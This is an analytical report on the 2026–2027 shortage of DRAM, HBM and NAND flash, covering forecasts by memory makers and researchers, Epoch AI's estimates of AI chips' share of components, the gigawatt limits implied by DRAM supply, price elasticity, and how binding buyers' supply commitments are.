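On a November earnings call that Herbst describes, Gerry Chen of Team Group said the worst period would last until the end of June 2027. He said supply and demand would not balance before the second half of 2028, and prices would not fall next year. His main reason was that AI servers take most DRAM output, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved capacity to HBM. This argument applies much better to DRAM than to flash, and TrendForce also expects a DRAM shortage in 2027.

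Team Group has profited from the shortage. Its gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter, and it made a net profit of about $111 million on record revenue. A module maker gains when chip prices rise between its purchase of the chips and its sale of the modules, and customers who expect higher prices have a reason to buy now. But the company is due to start production at a new plant in the second quarter of 2027, so it also stands to lose if its forecast is wrong.

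Some of those predicting a long shortage do not sell memory. In February, *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026), published by the research firm Gartner, forecast tight supplies of flash through 2027 and of DRAM through 2030. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, whom Herbst cites, expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and points out that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. ADATA, another module maker, gave the longest forecast, warning in July that the DRAM crisis might last ten more years, according to TechSpot's *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027* (2026).

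| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | February | Flash tight through 2027, DRAM through 2030 |
| Silicon Motion | June | Flash supply worse in 2027 |
| Phison | June | No end in sight for the flash shortage |
| ADATA | July | DRAM crisis may last ten more years |
| TrendForce | July | Flash eases in the second half of 2027; DRAM gap widens |
| Samsung | October | Memory short through 2028 |
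| SK Hynix | October | Memory short until 2030 |
| Team Group | November | No balance before the second half of 2028 |
| TrendForce | November | Flash surplus in 2027; DRAM still short |

TrendForce's November forecast for flash deserves the most weight because it includes the Chinese cuts and because TrendForce earns its money from research, whichever way prices move. Silicon Motion and Phison gave their forecasts five months earlier. For DRAM, the forecasters all expect a shortage in 2027 but disagree about later years. Forecasts that extend to 2030 and beyond are much less certain because they depend on factories not yet built and AI spending not yet approved.

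### Why DRAM output grows more slowly than demand

TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply was 1% to 2% short of demand in 2026, a smaller shortfall than for flash, but expected the gap to widen in 2027. In *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026), it forecast that new factories and process upgrades would increase DRAM output by 24% in 2027.

Makers had already used the quicker ways to raise output in 2026. They got more from existing factories, moved to finer processes, and switched production lines between products less often, since each switch takes up production time. Several plan to open new capacity in 2027. But TrendForce expects construction and equipment delays to push any meaningful increase into the second half of that year, and wafers take months to process, so the new lines will not add substantially to output until 2028.

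HBM takes up part of any capacity that makers add. At Micron's trade ratio, a bit of HBM uses three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5. The table shows how this slows growth in total output. In the table's example, a wafer yields three units of ordinary DRAM or one unit of HBM, and new equipment and better processes together raise capacity from 100 wafers to the equivalent of 129. HBM's share of wafers either stays at 20% or rises to 25%. These shares are invented, though TrendForce expects HBM's share to rise.

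| | 2026 | 2027, HBM share still 20% | 2027, HBM share 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, in 2026 wafers | 100 | 129 | 129 |
| HBM output | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Ordinary DRAM output | 240 | 310 | 290 |
| Total output | 260 | 335 | 322 |
| Growth in total output | | 29% | 24% |

The move to HBM reduces growth by five percentage points. HBM output rises by 61% and ordinary DRAM output by 21%, so a 24% growth rate for all DRAM could combine very different rates for the two types.

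The trade ratio also makes the balance sensitive to errors in the HBM demand forecast. If AI companies order 10 more units of HBM than forecast, factories have to make 30 fewer units of ordinary DRAM to supply them. Total demand is then 10 units higher than forecast and total output is 20 units lower, so the gap grows by 30 units.

The DRAM gap will widen in 2027 only if demand grows by more than 24%. If demand grew by 30%, a shortage of 1.5% would increase to about 6%. TrendForce expects demand to come from spending by North American cloud companies, new servers with Intel and AMD processors, and AI agents, which also need ordinary servers. It also expects each server to have more memory, partly because of additional HBM in AI servers and the use of SOCAMM, a removable module of low-power DRAM.

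The amount of memory in each server is probably the most important of these inputs. If servers use half of all DRAM and other demand falls by 5%, server demand has to grow by 53% for total demand to grow by 24%. With 20% more servers, each would need about 28% more DRAM. *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* lists the capacity of server memory modules as something that could change demand. If operators buy smaller modules to save money, the forecast shortage could shrink quickly.

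Money is another limit. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that capital spending by the major cloud companies will rise by 98% in 2026 and by a further 50% in 2027, with memory and flash taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If total spending in 2026 is 100, it would rise to 150 in 2027. Spending on memory and flash would rise from 47 to 102, while spending on everything else would fall from 53 to 48.

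These figures imply that cloud companies will spend about 9% less on processors, buildings, power and networks in 2027 than in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that server shipments will grow faster. Cloud companies may raise their budgets further or buy less memory than the forecast requires. TrendForce notes that some of them already spend more cash than their business brings in (negative free cash flow), and that this could affect their memory purchases.

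Events in the fourth quarter support the forecast of a continuing DRAM shortage. Some Chinese cloud companies cut 2027 DRAM orders not covered by long-term contracts, and North American companies quickly took the memory they gave up. For flash, the additional North American orders were smaller than the Chinese cuts. North American companies had evidently wanted more DRAM than they could get, which is a more direct sign of unmet AI demand than a comparison of world supply and demand. However, they may have stockpiled some of the DRAM, as Chinese companies did earlier with flash.

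Even so, TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to rise more slowly in each quarter of 2027 and perhaps to stop rising in the second half. Memory makers are more optimistic about demand. SK Hynix told investors in October that, counting deals still under negotiation, it has in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029. Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy at Samsung's chip division, said in November that neoclouds make up about 8% of the market, so their funding problems pose little threat to AI as a whole. The risk is greater for HBM in Nvidia's racks, if Nomura is right that neoclouds and SpaceX will take more than half of those racks in 2027.

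### How a disk shortage becomes a flash shortage

Cloud companies normally choose nearline hard disks for bulk storage because they are cheaper than flash, but they may pay more for SSDs when disks take too long to arrive. A company opening a data centre in three months, for example, can't wait a year for disks. QLC drives are the usual replacement because they offer the most capacity for the money of any SSD.

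This started to affect flash in 2025. According to TrendForce's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25, Driven by Spillover Demand*, the market had expected stable flash prices at the end of that year, until disk shortages and longer waits led cloud companies to order QLC drives urgently. A few large companies buy nearly all nearline disks, so flash demand can change within weeks if several of them change their plans. By March 2026, the flash shortage had worsened, and TrendForce's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges; Top Five NAND Flash Suppliers Post 23.8%* (2026) gave the continuing shift from disks as one reason.

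Moving a small fraction of disk demand to flash can have a large effect on the flash market. Suppose disk makers ship 1,500 EB in a year and customers want 10% more. If a third of the missing 150 EB moves to flash, flash demand rises by 50 EB. Citi's note implies world flash demand of 1,240 EB, so this would be a 4% increase, about the size of the whole flash shortage in 2026.

Adding the two shortages together would count those 50 EB twice, once in the disk shortage and again in the flash shortage. In this example, customers lack at most 150 EB of storage.

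The same link could reduce the flash surplus in 2027. If disks are still scarce when flash prices fall, more companies waiting for disks may buy SSDs instead. But if disk makers catch up first, some of the demand that moved to flash will probably return to disks, making the surplus larger than TrendForce expects.

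## Estimates of how much component supply AI chips take

AI buyers compete with phone and PC makers for most memory, but some components go almost entirely into AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of these chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's HBM by value and more than 90% of its CoWoS packaging in 2025. It estimated that they used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers, from which TSMC and a few others make processors. HBM and packaging were therefore more likely than logic wafers to have limited AI chip production, though the shares don't show how many more chips the designers wanted to build.

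### From chip sales to components

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type the designers sold, mostly from company revenue and analysts' reports, and then multiplies by the components in each chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for HBM:

**HBM used, in dollars = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield**

Dividing by the yield accounts for HBM lost when packaging fails. For example, one million Nvidia B300 chips with 288 GB each use $4.5 billion of HBM at an assumed $15 per GB and a 95% yield. For packaging and logic, the formula divides the number of chips by the number of good chips per wafer.

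The supply figures come from different kinds of evidence:

| Component | Evidence for supply | Supply compared with 2025 chips |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Micron's estimates of the HBM market | $31.6 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' estimates of factory capacity | 580,000–625,000 wafers |
| Advanced logic | TSMC's revenue divided by price per wafer, scaled up for other makers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers |

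A chip sold in March contains parts made months earlier, so the study compares 2025 chips with supply from an earlier period. It assumes that factories finish the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging, which also uses the HBM, happens about 8 weeks before. For logic, the supply period is therefore September 2024 to August 2025.

Epoch AI later shortened the logic lag to 10 weeks and compared components used during 2025 with supply in the same calendar year. This lowered the shares slightly, to about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10% for logic. The choice of period could explain the changes for packaging and logic, because in a fast-growing market, using a supply period a few weeks earlier makes the buyers' share look larger. The revised shares imply use of about 560,000 packaging wafers and 380,000 logic wafers, which would be 90% to 97% and 11% to 12% of the smaller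 supply in the table.

Sales figures also exclude chips that a company has made but not sold. Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates how much of this is for GPUs and divides that amount by the cost of making one to get a number of GPUs. It then adds 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that US export controls stopped Nvidia from selling to China, and about 700,000 unsold H200s. These chips all used HBM and packaging but added no computing capacity in 2025, so component use overstates the capacity that went into service.

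### How the simulation handles uncertainty

Almost every input is an estimate. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a triangular distribution, which is defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The probability falls in a straight line from the most likely value to zero at the lowest and highest values.

A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks a random value for every input and calculates the share. The table shows three such draws for the million B300s, with invented values and a total HBM market of $10 billion.

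| Draw | Price per GB | Packaging yield | HBM used | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14.00 | 95% | $4.2 billion | 42% |
| 2 | $16.50 | 93% | $5.1 billion | 51% |
| 3 | $13.00 | 97% | $3.9 billion | 39% |

Epoch AI's simulation makes 10,000 draws, according to its *FAQ*. The estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in the chosen input ranges, so if the true HBM price lies outside the range chosen for it, more draws will not correct the error.

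### How much room is left to outbid others

While output stays the same, the share of supply limits how much more of a component buyers can get by outbidding others:

**Largest possible increase = (1 − share) ÷ share**

With 10% of logic wafers, AI chip designers could double their supply if all other customers gave up a ninth of theirs. But with 90% of HBM, they would gain only 11% by taking all the rest, and would then have to wait for new capacity. Epoch AI therefore considers logic a less restrictive limit than HBM in 2024 and 2025.

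The logic figure combines TSMC's 5-nanometre and newer 3-nanometre processes, and a buyer that needs one can't always use the other. According to Epoch AI's figures, 3-nanometre supply was about 1.4 million wafers in 2025. If all 380,000 AI wafers had been 3-nanometre, the designers' share of that supply would have been 27%. Nvidia's Rubin uses the 3-nanometre process, and by March 2026 *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) listed a shortage of these wafers among the limits on AI computing. The low share for 2025 is therefore a poor guide to 2026.

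The HBM limit loosens as makers convert ordinary DRAM lines, which Fortune (2026) reported in March they were already doing.

### From a packaging shortage to an HBM shortage

Packaging was the first bottleneck in Epoch AI's data. In late 2024, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity but only about two-thirds of the HBM. By the end of 2025, they used a larger share of the HBM than of the CoWoS capacity.

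| Quarter | Four designers' share of packaging | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging constraint eased because TSMC expanded its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025. HBM supply tightened as Nvidia moved to chips with more memory, from 80 GB in the H100 to 288 GB in the B300.

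Export controls caused part of the early jump in the HBM share. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US restrictions took effect at the end of December 2024, then largely left the market. From the fourth quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, the four designers' purchases rose from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion, while the whole market shrank from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion. If the market had stayed at $7.5 billion, their share would have reached 74% instead of 85%. About half of the increase in share therefore came from the smaller market, and the rest from higher purchases.

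Epoch AI expects HBM to remain a bottleneck through 2027. Its component data end in 2025, before delays in testing HBM4, the next generation of HBM, held up some Rubin production.

### How reliable the HBM share is

Measuring HBM in dollars makes the result sensitive to price. The supply figure comes from memory makers' HBM revenue, while the demand figure depends on Epoch AI's estimate of the price per GB. If that estimate is 10% above the true price, the designers' share in 2025 was 82%, not 90%, and they could have bought up to 22% more HBM by outbidding other buyers. If it is 10% below, they already bought the entire supply.

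A share by value can also differ from a share by quantity. Suppose AI chip designers buy 80 units of new HBM at $15 each and others buy 20 units of an older type at $10. The designers have 80% of the units but 86% of the value. Epoch AI separately avoids prices by multiplying chip shipments by bandwidth, the rate at which each chip's HBM delivers data. It finds that total bandwidth grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, while the HBM market only doubled in dollar terms between 2024 and 2025. But newer HBM is faster, so bandwidth does not measure quantity either, and it can't give a share without a figure for world output in the same unit.

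The simulation also draws every input independently, although some of them move together. If HBM prices are higher than expected, both the cost of the designers' memory and the size of the market should rise. Independent draws can combine a high price with a small market, which makes the interval too wide and sometimes gives impossible results. In about 5% of the draws for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. Ignoring other links between inputs makes the interval too narrow. If the estimate for each designer could be 10% off and the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total of 90% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points. If the errors all come from the same wrong price, the total is uncertain by 9 points. The difference is small because Nvidia accounts for more than three-quarters of the total.

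The bandwidth study handles this better by giving more weight to draws that agree with known facts, such as a total of about two million H200s produced. The component study could use the same method to give less weight to draws with a share above 100%.

Inventories matter most at the end of 2025. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch AI assumes that GPUs make up 70% to 80% of its inventory and HBM 30% to 70% of the GPU materials. That gives $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of HBM. The middle estimate places about $1.0 billion of purchases in the fourth quarter, or 9% of that quarter's market. Without this stock, the 97% share would be about 88%. A company that can add to its HBM stock has enough HBM for the chips it is making that month, though it may be preparing for a later shortage. Google and Amazon may have stocks that the study leaves out, so their use is probably higher than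 estimated.

TrendForce's estimates for the four designers add up to 95% of HBM by value in 2025, similar to Epoch AI's 90%. This leaves other buyers with 5% or 10%, a twofold difference in how much HBM the four designers could still gain by outbidding them.

Even an exact share would not measure unmet demand, because AI companies would take nearly all HBM during a glut too. The packaging supply figure is an estimate of capacity, so the 16% that the four designers did not use at the end of 2025 may include idle capacity as well as capacity used for other customers.

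Buyers' behavior is better evidence of an HBM shortage. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. Fortune reported that AI firms had already secured HBM supply well into 2027. Buyers wanted more HBM than they could get, but neither source shows how many more chips they would have built with the extra supply.

### How many gigawatts the DRAM supply could support

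The calculation can also run in the other direction, from memory to accelerators:

**Most accelerators that can be built = memory available to AI ÷ memory per accelerator**

Multiplying the result by the power each accelerator needs gives a total in gigawatts (GW), the usual measure of data-centre size.

A widely repeated estimate from January 2026 is that current DRAM supply would support only 15 GW of AI infrastructure. Alderson's *The coming AI compute crunch* attributes it to a note from the investment bank Macquarie but does not give the bank's calculation. Korea Economic Daily's *Should I buy even now?* describes a note on memory by Macquarie's Daniel Kim, who saw no clear solution to the shortage through 2028. The Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to 340,000 won, SK hynix to 1.7 million won* (2026) dates the price targets in that note to early January. Neither article mentions 15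 GW, so Alderson may be citing a different note. *DRAM Shortage Will Constrain AI Infrastructure Buildout Through 2027*, a summary of Alderson's post, repeats the figure without naming Macquarie or adding evidence.

Macquarie's steps are missing, but other figures can be used to test its result. Alderson equates 7.5 GW with about 2 million of Nvidia's GB200s, or 3.75 kilowatts each. A GB200 is a module with two GPUs and one CPU, and an NVL72 rack holds 36 modules. Each GPU has 192 GB of HBM. PC Gamer gives up to 17 TB of DRAM for a full rack. That matches 480 GB of LPDDR5X per module, so the figure appears to leave out the HBM. Adding the 384 GB of HBM on the two GPUs gives 864 GB of DRAM per module.

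At 3.75 kilowatts each, 15 GW is 4 million modules. They need 1.5 EB of HBM and 1.9 EB of LPDDR5X. A December 2025 report by TrendForce puts world DRAM capacity in 2026 at 40 EB, so the modules would use less than 9% of one year's bits. But the same report puts the trade ratio between HBM and ordinary DRAM at 4 to 1, compared with Micron's 3 to 1:

**1.54 × 4 + 1.92 = 8.1 EB of ordinary DRAM, or 20% of 40 EB**

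TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, put AI's use of DRAM at nearly 20% of output on an equivalent basis. An analyst who assigned AI a fifth of one year's DRAM would get about 15 GW. Macquarie may have done something similar, but the match could be a coincidence.

If so, 15 GW is a limit for one year. Alderson instead splits it across 2026 and 2027, at 7.5 GW a year, which is almost certainly wrong. Nomura forecasts 60,000 NVL72 racks in 2026, which comes to 8.1 GW at Alderson's power figure. That total excludes Nvidia's smaller systems and all chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

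Even 15 GW a year may be too low, because the Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in KeyBanc's forecast for 2026 would need about 14 to 15 GW on their own. This assumes 1.9 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU and 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, the second figure being implied by Nvidia's numbers for a 100-megawatt site. Other companies' chips would take the total well past 15 GW if all the chips reached data centres.

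The result also depends heavily on the type of system and on how much DRAM AI buyers can get:

| Share of DRAM capacity for AI | System | Capacity to make 1 GB of HBM, relative to ordinary DRAM | GW supported in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GB200 | 4 times | 15 |
| 20% | GB200 | 3 times | 18 |
| 20% | Vera Rubin, full CPU memory | 4 times | 10 |
| 20% | Vera Rubin, half the CPU memory | 4 times | 13 |
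| 30% | GB200 | 4 times | 22 |

The first column, AI's share of DRAM, is the only one that depends on who gets the memory, and it is the weakest part of the argument for a limit. No factory reserves exactly a fifth of its DRAM for AI. If AI companies outbid phone makers and their share rises from 20% to 30%, the limit rises by half. The 15 GW figure is therefore what AI companies could build under one assumed allocation of DRAM. Alderson calls it "a really hard constraint", but that description would fit a calculation based on HBM output much better.

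### AI's share of DRAM

The amount of DRAM AI buyers could still take from others depends on the share they already have. Published figures for that share in 2026 count different things and range from 12% to 51%.

| Source | What it counts | Share of DRAM in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Korean forecast to 2035 | DRAM for AI | 12% of bits demanded |
| TrendForce | AI use, adjusted for HBM's extra capacity | Nearly 20% of output |
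| Pant | All servers | 38% of bits, 45% of revenue |
| *2027년 추정치 상향 구간 진입* | HBM and standard server memory modules | 51% of bits supplied |

The lowest figure, from a forecast to 2035 on the Korean investment site AlphaSquare, is for AI alone. The highest, from the Korean broker's report *2027년 추정치 상향 구간 진입* (2026), includes memory modules for servers that may not run AI models. Pant's *Forecast* (2026), a summary published by Gartner, gives servers a larger share of revenue than of bits, so a bit of server DRAM sells for about a third more than a bit for other uses. If AI takes 12% of DRAM, it could in principle take several times as much as it does now, but if it already takes 51%, its supply could not quite double.

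Agreements to buy DRAM can overstate a buyer's share of supply. Alderson repeats a rumour that OpenAI had bought 40% of the world's DRAM. CSIS describes reported agreements for "up to" 900,000 wafers a month, but OpenAI's share should include only the wafers that makers deliver. For comparison, EMSNow's *Micron Reveals Three Culprits Behind Memory Crunch* puts SK Hynix's output at about 160,000 wafers a month, though that figure apparently covers only HBM.

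Other estimates measure memory's share of AI spending, which can rise because memory becomes more expensive, even if AI takes no more of the output. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. For whole data centres, Deloitte expects hyperscalers to spend roughly 30% of their 2026 investment on memory, and MUFG's *1/3 of Hyperscaler Capex Directed Toward Memory Chips* (2026) gives about a third.

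### AI's share of flash

The highest figure for flash, 80% of NAND capacity going to AI, comes from the controller maker Silicon Motion. TechNews' *AI 吃掉八成 NAND 產能* (2026) reported it in a June headline. A month later, TrendForce estimated that phones and notebooks still took nearly 40% of flash, which would leave only a little over 60% for everything else, including ordinary servers. The two figures therefore cannot both be shares of all flash. The 80% may refer to new capacity or to one type of flash.

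Other estimates combine flash with DRAM. TrendForce reported in May that Micron thought AI demand for both could exceed 50% of the industry's total, while Humphreys (2026) wrote in August that data centres would take almost 50% of the world's memory supply. AI data centres can't use more than all data centres do, so the figures probably differ in method, perhaps because one is in dollars and the other in bits. Neither source gives a share for flash alone.

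The best available figure is TrendForce's estimate that servers took more than 40% of flash by July 2026. This includes ordinary servers for websites, databases and office software, so AI's share must be lower. Even if AI used all the server flash, and that was 42% of supply, AI buyers could more than double what they get by outbidding other buyers. In this respect, flash is much closer to logic wafers in 2025 than to HBM.

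Citi's forecast for context storage passes the same test. The forecast calls for 115.2 EB in 2027, and Citi's figures imply a world total of about 1,240 EB. If servers already take 42% of that, other customers have about 720 EB. Without any growth in output, those customers would have to give up 16% of their supply to equip every rack in the forecast, or 25% if the world total is the 800 EB that Tom's Hardware used. Either cut would hurt phone and PC makers, but TrendForce expects output to grow by 25% to 30% in 2027. That growth would cover all 115.2 EB if other server demand did not use it up first.

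The supply of flash chips is therefore unlikely to limit how many Vera Rubin racks can be built, though yield and testing problems with high-capacity SSDs could still delay some racks.

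## Prices, contracts and statements by buyers and sellers

AI companies can get more flash and ordinary DRAM by outbidding other customers, and in 2026 prices rose steeply. If TrendForce's quarterly forecasts were right, contract prices for ordinary DRAM roughly quadrupled over the year. A rise like that is good evidence that buyers wanted more than makers offered at the old price. Converting it into a shortfall in exabytes also requires an estimate of how much less memory people buy when it costs more, which is hard to measure.

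### What a price rise shows

Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity buyers want by about 0.5%. If the price rises until buyers want exactly what the factories make, then:

**Demand at the old price = output × (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity**

Suppose factories make 100 EB of flash and its price doubles.

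| Elasticity | Demand at the old price | Shortfall at the old price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107 EB | 7 EB |
| 0.5 | 141 EB | 41 EB |

One shortfall is six times the other, but output and price alone aren't enough to tell which row is right. The price could also double with no change in demand if makers cut output.

Phone and PC shipments give a rough idea of the price elasticity of memory demand. They fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. If a fourfold rise in memory prices caused the whole fall, the elasticity was about 0.16. The true figure would be higher if manufacturers also put less memory in each device, and lower if shipments fell partly for other reasons.

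Buyers respond more strongly to high prices as time passes. Phone brands accepted suppliers' prices almost unconditionally in the first half of 2026, but by the third quarter they were resisting, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. Cloud companies can return to hard disks for some of their storage. TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26* puts QLC flash at 15 times the price of hard disk per gigabyte and warns that this price gap threatens long-term growth in high-capacity SSDs.

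### Contract and spot prices in 2026

Large customers negotiate contract prices with chipmakers, usually for a month or a quarter. Module makers and traders pay spot prices for chips available immediately. Spot prices react faster but apply to a small part of the market.

The table shows TrendForce's forecasts of contract prices, each made within about five weeks of the start of the quarter. The forecasts for the first three quarters come from TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). The fourth-quarter forecast comes from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

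| Quarter of 2026 | Ordinary DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| First | +90–95% | +55–60% |
| Second | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| Third | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| Fourth | +10–15% | +15–20% |
| All four, compounded | 3.7 to 4.3 times | 3.3 to 3.9 times |

Recorded prices rose on a similar scale. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to figures that TechRadar repeats from Fortune. The later price is 5.5 times the earlier one, though the period also includes the last months of 2025.

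The slower price rises in the second half don't prove that the shortage was shrinking. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that long-term agreements put price ceilings on nearly half of DRAM purchases. If a ceiling holds the price increase on half the volume to 5% and the average price rises by 12.5%, buyers without a ceiling pay 20% more. TrendForce also thinks PC and phone makers are near the limit of what they can pay.

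Makers can ration supply instead of raising prices further. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading DRAM makers to fall by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, so those sources are probably describing what smaller customers will receive.

Spot prices are even harder to interpret. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Spillover from HBM to NAND* (2026) reports that a common 512-gigabit flash chip reached $21.13 on 17 August, up 11.6% in three weeks, and cites Korean press reports that attribute the rise to Nvidia's context storage. But KeyBanc's 6,000 racks would need 6.9 EB at Citi's capacity per rack, about 0.6% of the world demand implied by Citi's note. That would raise the price of all flash by 11.6% only if the elasticity were about 0.05.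 Expectations could move the small spot market much more easily, and they can also reverse. TechSpot later reported that flash prices had fallen 20% in two weeks.

Forecasts for 2027 changed quickly too. On 6 November, according to TechRadar, TrendForce expected DRAM price rises to accelerate in the first quarter. Twelve days later it forecast a rise of 5% to 10% for that quarter, less than the 10% to 15% it expected for the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the new forecast also included rises of 3% to 8% in the second quarter and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. Together, the four quarterly rises would increase DRAM prices by 8% to 31% over the year.

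### Separating price from quantity

Suppliers' revenue combines price and quantity. If bit growth is known, the price change is:

**Price growth = (1 + revenue growth) ÷ (1 + bit growth) − 1**

The flash figures in the table come from Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*. The Kioxia forecast is an average of analysts' estimates from Garg (2026), in *AI-driven NAND pricing surge set to fuel Kioxia's growth*. The DRAM row combines TrendForce's figure for revenue growth with Counterpoint's figure for bit growth.

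| | Revenue growth | Bit growth | Growth in price per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flash, third quarter of 2026, on the year | about 400% | 14% | about 340% |
| All flash, same quarter, on the previous quarter | 23% | 6% | 16% |
| All DRAM, same quarter, on the previous quarter | 24.5% | 4% | 20% |
| Kioxia, year to March 2027 (forecast) | 319% | 19% | 255% |

TechRadar reports a 369% rise in DRAM revenue over a year alongside a 4% rise in shipments, but TMTPost's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specifies that the 4% is growth since the previous quarter. Using both figures to calculate the annual price rise would overstate it if shipments grew by more than 4% over the year.

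An average price can also rise because the product mix changes. SK Hynix's average flash price rose by just over 20% in the third quarter while its shipments barely changed, and Choi attributes this to a shift towards SSDs for data centres. Some of the 16% rise for the whole industry therefore comes from a shift towards more expensive products.

Even with these corrections, price accounts for most of the growth. The elasticity formula implies that if flash prices had not risen 340% in a year, buyers would have wanted 16% more flash than makers shipped, assuming an elasticity of 0.1, or 109% more, assuming 0.5. TrendForce's estimate of a 4% to 5% shortage in 2026 is much lower because it leaves out buyers whom high prices had already deterred.

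Counterpoint Research reports that SanDisk's revenue rose 175% to $20.25 billion in its fiscal year 2026, which ended around mid-2026. If its shipments grew about 15%, close to the industry's rate, its average price rose about 140%.

SanDisk's gross margin provides a second check. *샌디스크, 1Q 매출 378% 급증…데이터센터가 성장 견인* (박, 2026) reports revenue of $11.03 billion for the quarter to 2 October, up 378% from a year earlier, and a gross margin of 85.1%, up 55.2 percentage points. SanDisk's cost of goods sold was therefore about $1.64 billion, compared with $1.62 billion a year earlier. If its cost per bit fell by 10%, it sold about 13% more bits. Nearly all the extra $8.7 billion in revenue came from higher prices.

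SanDisk's managers told investors that about 60% of the quarter's revenue growth came from volume and 40% from price, according to Wallstreetcn. These shares must refer to the 23% growth since the previous quarter. If volume had contributed 60% of the growth over the year, SanDisk would have sold more than three times as many bits at almost the same total cost.

Forecasts of the market's value also need to be separated into price and volume. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised its forecast for the 2026 memory market by 61%, from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion. Factories can't increase a year's output by anywhere near 61% at short notice. If TrendForce raised its volume forecast by 5%, which would be a large change, its price forecast rose by 54%.

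In August, Gartner (2026) forecast $837.3 billion for the same year, up from $220.1 billion in 2025. Both forecasts now look low. DRAM revenue was $97 billion in the first quarter, according to Counterpoint, and about $155 billion in the second and $193 billion in the third, based on TrendForce's figures. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, DRAM revenue will reach $637 billion for the year. SanDisk estimates the flash market at more than $300 billion, which would bring the total to about $940 billion. Forecasters can therefore be wrong by $50 billion to $100 billion even if they predict the number of bits correctly.

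### Which commitments are binding

A buyer's commitment is better evidence of demand than a price if the commitment is expensive to break. The best-known commitments of 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in how much breaking them would cost.

| Commitment | Main terms | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| SanDisk's agreements with eight customers | Four years or more, with volumes set by quarter, price floors and ceilings, and minimum financial guarantees | Yes, on both sides |
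| US cloud companies' agreements for server DRAM | Several years, with limits on price rises | Yes for the seller's prices; less clear for the buyer's volumes |
| Customers' reported offers to pay for SK Hynix production lines | Money for new lines, including lithography machines | No, unless SK Hynix accepts and both sides sign |
| OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix | Up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month | No, as announced |

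SanDisk's agreements are the firmest. They cover about half of the bits it expects to sell in fiscal 2027 and two-thirds in fiscal 2028, and Counterpoint Research describes the guarantees as enforceable. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) emphasises that the DRAM agreements stop suppliers from raising prices for the cloud companies that signed, so those companies may have signed mainly to insure against higher prices.

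Epoch AI cites press reports that customers have offered to pay for production lines at SK Hynix. The offers show that some customers expect HBM to stay scarce for years, because a new line takes that long to pay off. They would be strong evidence if they became contracts, because a customer that pays for a line loses money if it later doesn't need the memory.

OpenAI announced its agreements in October 2025 as letters of intent, which normally don't oblige either side to trade. In *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, Burch (2026) quotes Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, as saying that OpenAI was "seeking to order" the wafers in 2029. In February 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix could together process about 1.3 million wafers a month, so OpenAI's 900,000 would have been 69% of their capacity. TechRadar reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman later met about 50 Samsung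 executives, but neither company announced a supply deal.

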